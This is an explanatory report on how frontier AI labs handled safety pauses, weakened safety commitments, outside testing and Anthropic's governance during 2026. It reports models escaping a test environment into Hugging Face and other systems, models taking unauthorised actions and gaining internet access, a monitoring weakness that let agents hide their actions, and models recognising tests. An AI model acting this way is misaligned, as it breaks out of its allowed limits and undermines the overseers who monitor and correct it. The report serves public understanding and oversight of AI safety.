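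### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had better safeguards.

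OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. On 25 September, it announced another pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

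| | August pause | September pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning on its next models for customers | Training and testing of its latest models, and internal use of them with tools |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and work on products | ChatGPT and sales to software developers |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the length of the September pause. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the company's announcement in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, gives the pause's scope. Reporters learned the dates and scope of both pauses from OpenAI, and no outside body has confirmed that the training stopped.

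Neither pause affected OpenAI's existing sales, which kept growing fast in the third quarter. Any loss will come later, if its next models reach customers late. OpenAI said that the August measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts put the computing needed to investigate the July incident at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, excluding stock pay, so even the high estimate is less than it spends in two hours.

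The permanent costs could be higher. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for monitored inference, so monitoring $1 billion of inference would cost another $200 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers.

The August slowdown kept Astra off the market only briefly. By 8 September, OpenAI's finance chief was promoting it in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Three weeks earlier, Altman had told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably follow their developers' intentions. Both statements can be true if every other lab's models are worse, but Friar's piece did not mention the misalignment Altman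 had described.

OpenAI had several reasons to pause besides the danger itself. Its head of ethics and three other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the o3 schedule. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that politicians were also pressing the labs to slow down, although President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

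A shortage of chips may have made the September pause less expensive for OpenAI, because chips that are not training a model can sometimes serve customers. That month, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But if OpenAI had only wanted to free up chips, it would not have needed to announce an embarrassing security failure, or to abandon the affected training run and start again, as 北京商报 reported it would.

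On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The paper describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used for aircraft, as an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI did not claim to have reached that standard. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the paper.

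### Anthropic's decision not to pause

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause. It argued in a 186-page report that its models would be safe enough if it followed the safeguards described there. Its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Seventeen involved an Anthropic model, mostly Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That doesn't prove Anthropic's models were more dangerous, since the count depends on how many tests each model took and how hard those tests were.

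北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and suspended training it considered non-essential. But Anthropic kept its main programme going, two months after calling for an industry-wide pause and two months before publishing its prospectus. A halt then would have been awkward to explain to investors. Anthropic may also have believed its own safety argument, and nothing it has published shows which reason mattered more.

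### Which motives fit the decisions

Revenue and rivalry are hard to separate as motives, because a lab that falls behind a rival also loses customers. The table gives the best-fitting explanation for each decision and the main reason to doubt it.

| Decision | Best explanation | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week to test GPT-4o | Rivalry with Google | No document shows why OpenAI chose the date |
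| Days to test o3 | Rivalry, especially with DeepSeek | Most witnesses are anonymous |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report | Rivalry with OpenAI | It may have been carelessness |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Growth in use, which leads to revenue | OpenAI also lacked a test for flattery |
| Withholding Mythos Preview | Fear of harm | Scarce chips may have made it cheap |
| Removing hacking material from Kimi | Fear of harm or of blame | Moonshot gave up little |
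| OpenAI's two pauses | Fear of another accident, backed by a written rule in August | Staff and politicians were pressing for action |
| Anthropic's refusal to pause | Unclear | It was confident in its safeguards and close to a share sale |

Google's case helps separate the two commercial motives. Alphabet had no urgent need for money and could easily have waited three weeks for a model card. It still published its safety report late, so giving the other labs more money would not remove the pressure to hurry.

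In August 2026, OpenAI was making large losses and paused twice, while Anthropic was close to breaking even and carried on. These events also fit badly with the idea that the lab most in need of money takes the most risks. OpenAI had suffered the worse accident, which may be enough to explain the difference. The timing of the labs' share sales could also matter. Altman was already leaning in June towards a 2027 listing for OpenAI, SiliconANGLE reported, while Anthropic was within months of its own. A lab may be under more pressure just before it asks the public for money than during a long period of losses that its investors expect.

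Belief in the mission is the hardest motive to test, because it can justify either withholding a dangerous model or hurrying to stay ahead of a less careful lab. Amodei told Chang that leading the industry was valuable for "the ability to pull the ecosystem along with us", not for beating rivals for its own sake. On that view, commercial success is part of the safety plan, so a release that earns money can be evidence of either belief in the mission or the need for revenue.

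A better test is how much a lab will give up. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public for about two months, OpenAI paused for a total of 25 days, and Moonshot accepted a 9.5-point fall in one test score. All three kept selling their other models. These decisions are good evidence that frontier labs will accept a delay of weeks when they see a specific danger, but they don't show what a lab would do if safety required giving up a year of progress or much of its existing revenue.

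### What leaks and announcements leave out

Outsiders hear about hurried releases mainly from unhappy employees and about careful ones mainly from the company, and they hear almost nothing about ordinary releases. Suppose a lab rushes four of its 20 releases, delays two and handles the other 14 normally. If employees leak word that two releases were rushed and the company announces both delays, the public hears about four releases, half of them rushed. The lab would appear to rush half of its releases, although it rushed only a fifth.

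Safety problems can also go unreported. Staff with valuable shares or confidentiality agreements may keep quiet, and a lab can choose when to describe its own restraint. OpenAI disclosed the August pause afterwards, in a statement that also presented the company as responsible. It explained the update that made its model flatter users only after users had complained. If the fault had been one that users couldn't see, such as a weaker safeguard against biological weapons, the public might never have heard about it.

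OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own expert testers is more credible than Amodei's claim that caution had cost Anthropic money. The admission made OpenAI look bad, so the company had little reason to make it up, whereas Amodei's claim made Anthropic's caution look sincere. His claim may still be true, but he could have supported it with an estimate of the lost sales.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this if a lab gives them access. In October 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood said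 they had not verified the fixes.

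## Changes in safety commitments, testing and research budgets

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 partly because its written framework required it to. But labs write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and dropped that promise in February 2026. Other labs have loosened similar promises, though some have also added reviews and reports.

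### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made a catastrophic attack substantially easier or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

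Anthropic had to have each level's safeguards ready before it trained or released a model at that level. It planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. The tests were meant to warn Anthropic while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of becoming dangerous. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, Anthropic would stop training.

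Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It would keep selling its existing models during a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using the dangers of other companies' models to excuse its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It would loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

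Anthropic presented this as a firm promise. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

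Anthropic had already added a large exception to this promise in October 2024, when it gave itself permission to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests.

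In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that such theft added little to the risks in question, which is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

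| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Explain the risk in a public report, and delay only in certain situations |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can help justify going ahead, with approval from the board and a separate trust |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required before training at the next level | Partly public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and partly advice to the industry |
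| Risk reports | Test results, where possible | An overall assessment every three to six months |
| Finances | Planned so that it could afford a pause | No promise |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safeguards. If three labs are careful and a fourth, equally advanced, is not, neither condition holds and Anthropic has no duty to wait. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready.

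Under Version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. This threshold could soon matter, because Anthropic warned investors in November that it might be about to meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to similar decisions if labs had perfect information about their rivals. But labs know little about each other's safeguards, so the starting point often determines the decision.

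Anthropic didn't weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduced at a similar cost. But the new policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos six weeks later. A lab can evidently be careful without a rule requiring it, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to. By July, Anthropic had amended the policy four more times, according to the change log in version 3.4.

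### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published with the new policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

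Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the old policy would have forced it to pause or slow down, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible "per unit of business pain", because staff may resist or evade burdensome rules that achieve little.

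This is rare evidence from inside a lab that the burden of following a safety rule can bias the judgement of whether it applies. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing most of that burden. It could instead have let outsiders with no stake in the answer decide whether the rule applied to a model. Version 3.0 moves only slightly in that direction, by requiring outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

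Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the change abandoned many commitments and treated it as a matter of trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, and that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions if rivals rushed ahead. A third commenter pointed out that Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, both stood to gain from a share sale.

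The original text supports the critics. Anthropic's 2023 promise did not depend on what its rivals did, and the company encouraged people to rely on it. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it added the broad exception for rivals 16 months before version 3.0.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a lab that stopped training would alarm governments far more than one that published a worrying report and kept training.

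### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two danger levels. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

The 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

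The exception makes sense if a dangerous ability is already available to everyone. If criminals can use a rival's model to write malware, OpenAI loses sales by blocking the same requests and may protect few people. But every lab can make this argument. If five labs each decide that an extra half percentage point of risk isn't meaningful, together they add 2.5 points. Anthropic refused to compare itself with rivals in 2023 for this reason.

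OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024. OpenAI can invoke its exception only after a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could invoke its own when a rival was on track to build one. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is also useful because, if OpenAI keeps it, outsiders would know when the company had lowered its standards.

The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI formally tracks, less than a year after GPT-4o came close to its limit for persuasion. CNBC reported that critics also objected to OpenAI removing a requirement to test fine-tuned models, versions given extra training for a particular use.

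### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

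The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts". Existential safety, which covers the risk that people lose control of AI, was the industry's weakest category.

The panel included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, professors who are all seriously worried about advanced AI, so it was not a neutral sample of experts. The institute also organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Less worried reviewers might have given higher grades for the same evidence. But anyone can check the finding about pause commitments by comparing old and new policies, and Anthropic's policies support it.

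The grades also partly measure openness. Reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research and news reports, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. All three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer. A company that kept good safeguards private would have scored badly. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers add their own safeguards. Safeguards added by a bank may protect its customers, but they don't restrict a criminal who downloads the same model.

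### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI made the clearest promise any lab has made about safety resources: 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do on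 safety.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the rate Amodei gave for the industry, every 100 chips in the first year would become 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. A team that kept 20 chips throughout would get 2% of the total over the four years, and less than 1% in the last year. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

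A fifth of OpenAI's compute in later years would have cost far more. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, so a fifth would have cost about $3.4 billion. If OpenAI had promised a fixed share of each year's compute, the amount would have grown with the company, but the promise would also have become harder to keep as customers demanded more compute.

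### Research staff and budgets

The pressure that Leike described also affected teams outside safety. In May 2025, CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees of the companies it covered. People familiar with the matter said that Meta's group building commercial AI models had taken staff and computing resources from FAIR, the company's long-established research laboratory. Meta replied that it remained strongly committed to FAIR.

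Much of FAIR's work had little to do with safety, so its decline is mainly evidence that products were displacing long-term research. CNBC's evidence about Google is more relevant to safety. In a February 2025 memo, co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google "can't keep building nanny products", which he described as overrun with filters. Google told CNBC that it had always been committed to developing AI responsibly.

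OpenAI's replies to CNBC show why shorter testing is hard to interpret. Its o1 model card listed safety tests on earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said these versions were nearly final and the later changes too small to matter, but conceded that OpenAI should have explained the difference more clearly. He attributed the shorter testing times to better methods. A spokesperson said the company had put more staff and computing into safety tests and was paying more outside experts. If so, OpenAI could have been spending more on testing while testing each model for fewer days.

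A safety budget would help settle such disputes, but the available figures mostly describe single projects. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't separate safety from capability. It also moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability during the summer, which doesn't show how many staff work there in total. Without totals for several years, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is growing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals.

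OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for the work it covers, and it is one of the few safety measures for which such a figure has been published. It checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

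This 20% is separate from the 2023 promise. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving, while the Superalignment team was trying to build models that wouldn't misbehave. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### Less time and access for outside testers

Outside testers depend on the labs for access to models. In July 2026, some told Axios that they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported that labs often gave several testers one shared connection with a usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

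Better models also need harder and more expensive tests. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, for a tougher version of a popular hacking test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One frontier lab told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but could endanger other people's systems.

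A large lab could easily pay for such a test, but the tester would then depend on the lab even more. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because it gives them access voluntarily. He attributed the short deadlines and limited access to that problem. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a longer test might not show how a model behaves in normal use.

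Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing company Apollo Research, argued that release was no longer the most important time to test, because a misaligned model could do harm during training. Testers might also face less commercial pressure at that stage. Once a model is ready to sell, each week of delay costs revenue, but a tester who finds a fault during training may have time to study it before anyone has set a launch date.

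### Where labs have added safeguards

OpenAI adopted some of these ideas in November 2026. It described separate safeguards for research, internal use, and release to customers, and now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that it had called an aspiration in September. During research, models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

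Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It also set rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working inside the company should ease the problem of short, limited access, though OpenAI still chooses the assessors and could end the arrangement.

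OpenAI took these measures after a serious accident, not simply through long-term planning, but they are stricter than its earlier practice. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it thinks the framework no longer suits its models. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. The new framework will show whether OpenAI keeps the rule that made it slow down.

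Anthropic's earlier policy also had lasting effects. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company would not have made Claude as hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public promise gave them a reason to help. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

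Some promises have since become legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine is far smaller than the $1.1 billion that a month's delay cost the lab in the earlier example, though a public violation could also damage a lab's reputation. Because the law largely lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are, it gives them an incentive to promise less as well as to keep their promises.

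### Why a lab might weaken a promise

A lab might weaken a safety promise because keeping it would hurt sales, because keeping it would achieve nothing unless other labs did the same, or because the original promise was unworkable. All three reasons can be partly true, but each would lead the lab to behave differently.

| Explanation | What a lab would do if it were the main reason | Evidence from Anthropic |
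| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial pressure | Drop the promises that cost most, and resist strict rules even if they bind its rivals | Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models fell below costly thresholds |
| Acting alone is pointless | Slow down when it is clearly ahead, or when rivals accept the same limits | It promises to do both, but nobody has seen it tested |
| The first version was unworkable | Replace it with rules that are easier to apply but equally strict | It kept the safeguards that worked, but replaced the duty to pause with reports and goals |

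The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that fundraising led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic made the commitment when it was worth about $4 billion and removed it in the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. It doesn't claim that one caused the other. Anthropic announced at least five large investments in the 15 months from March 2025 to May 2026, so a month chosen at random from that period had about a one-in-three chance of including one. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before most of the company's growth.

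Competition, which is itself partly commercial, explains some changes that a shortage of money can't. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to rich companies, yet the index's reviewers found that they had weakened their safety promises too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

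Anthropic could now afford a fairly long pause, because it had about $264 billion in cash and credit after its November share sale. If it released nothing new for a year and lost customers at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' model, in a market that wasn't growing, its revenue for the year would be about $29 billion. After paying $70.7 billion for compute and $20 billion for everything else, it would still have roughly $200 billion. But it would have lost seven eighths of its market share, and its shares would probably be worth far less. So if Anthropic refused to pause for a few months today, the reason could be fear of losing customers, but not fear of bankruptcy.

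The idea that the first version was unworkable is convincing for the strongest security measures, which RAND also considered out of reach. It doesn't explain why Anthropic completely dropped the duty to pause. The company could have kept that duty for safeguards it knew how to build, or limited any pause to a few months. Williams and Freund think it could have made more promises of its own with relatively little sacrifice, such as requiring board approval before releasing its most capable models.

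Internal records would help separate these motives, especially any estimate of the revenue a pause would cost and the dates when staff first called the rules unworkable. Lobbying is easier to observe. If a lab weakened its promise only because rivals wouldn't match it, it should support a strict law that applies to everyone, even one that would cut its own sales. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI down, but it offered to pause only if the other frontier labs verifiably did the same, as Tech Trenches notes. Williams and Freund had judged in March that Anthropic's push for stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument required.

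## Who at a lab can put safety before revenue

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, so a chief executive who gives up too much revenue can lose the job. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed this arrangement so that shareholders can't simply demand more profit, but the changes don't necessarily let anyone make a reluctant chief executive slow down.

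### Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. On the cover of its prospectus, it tells investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware law doesn't rank these interests or set an amount of profit that directors may give up. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision, without a personal conflict of interest, that a person of sound judgement could approve. Either delaying a model for three months or releasing it on time would probably pass that test. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's structure wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the legal form "allows"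 directors to pursue profit and the mission together.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's early December price of $119, $2 million is about 17,000 shares, so any large pension fund could qualify. Someone injured by a model could sue over the injury, but not sue the directors for putting profit before the public.

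Directors of an ordinary company can also pay for safety if they think it will be profitable in the long run. The legal form probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company. An ordinary board that has decided to sell usually has to take the best price, while Anthropic's board could turn down a buyer it thought reckless.

### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money.

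| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
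| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would weigh the public's interests when its decisions could reach far beyond the company. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) says trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees but exempts companies that a single holder controls.

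Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, they couldn't forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could advise against the release, or replace their four directors with people who would order a delay or dismiss Amodei. Replacing directors is a powerful option, but it is slow and drastic, and the trustees would need to know about the danger in time. The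 board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, who could warn of the danger earlier.

An empty board seat can weaken the trust. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Amodei could therefore have won a vote on a release even if every director chosen by the trust had opposed him.

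If Amodei wanted to delay a profitable model, investors who objected could do almost nothing, because the trust and the founders together elect every director. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious leaders from investors much better than it protects the public when leaders are not cautious.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share sale, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust's full rules, so outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority shareholders needed to change its powers.

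Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, loops found, so any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions but still described its rules as undisclosed.

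Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees' votes are hard to predict, because many own shares that a long delay could devalue, but many also joined because of the mission.

The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors that the trust doesn't choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace it all at once. The trust's own share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone.

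### What the public bought

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, roughly 6% of the company, at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. According to Anthropic, $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven business partners bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares, which have no general vote, at the same price.

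Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg (2026) reports one exception in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. Even then the founders have a large say, because they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than the public bought in the offering.

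Shareholders can't make Anthropic release a model, start or cancel a pause, or replace Amodei. They can sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them, which gives Anthropic a reason to describe its safety problems accurately. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors would pay less because of the company's public purpose. Anthropic ended up selling its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it first proposed. The company's structure may have put off some buyers, but not enough to hurt the sale.

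People whom nobody can outvote can still face financial pressure. A falling share price reduces what employees earn and makes new funding more expensive. Suppliers can also have influence without votes. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. But Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Google, for instance, has promised another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used these rights to influence the company.

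### What the prospectus promises about safety

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" mainly protects the company, since shareholders can't easily claim later that it hid the danger. The warning doesn't oblige Anthropic to spend anything on reducing the risk.

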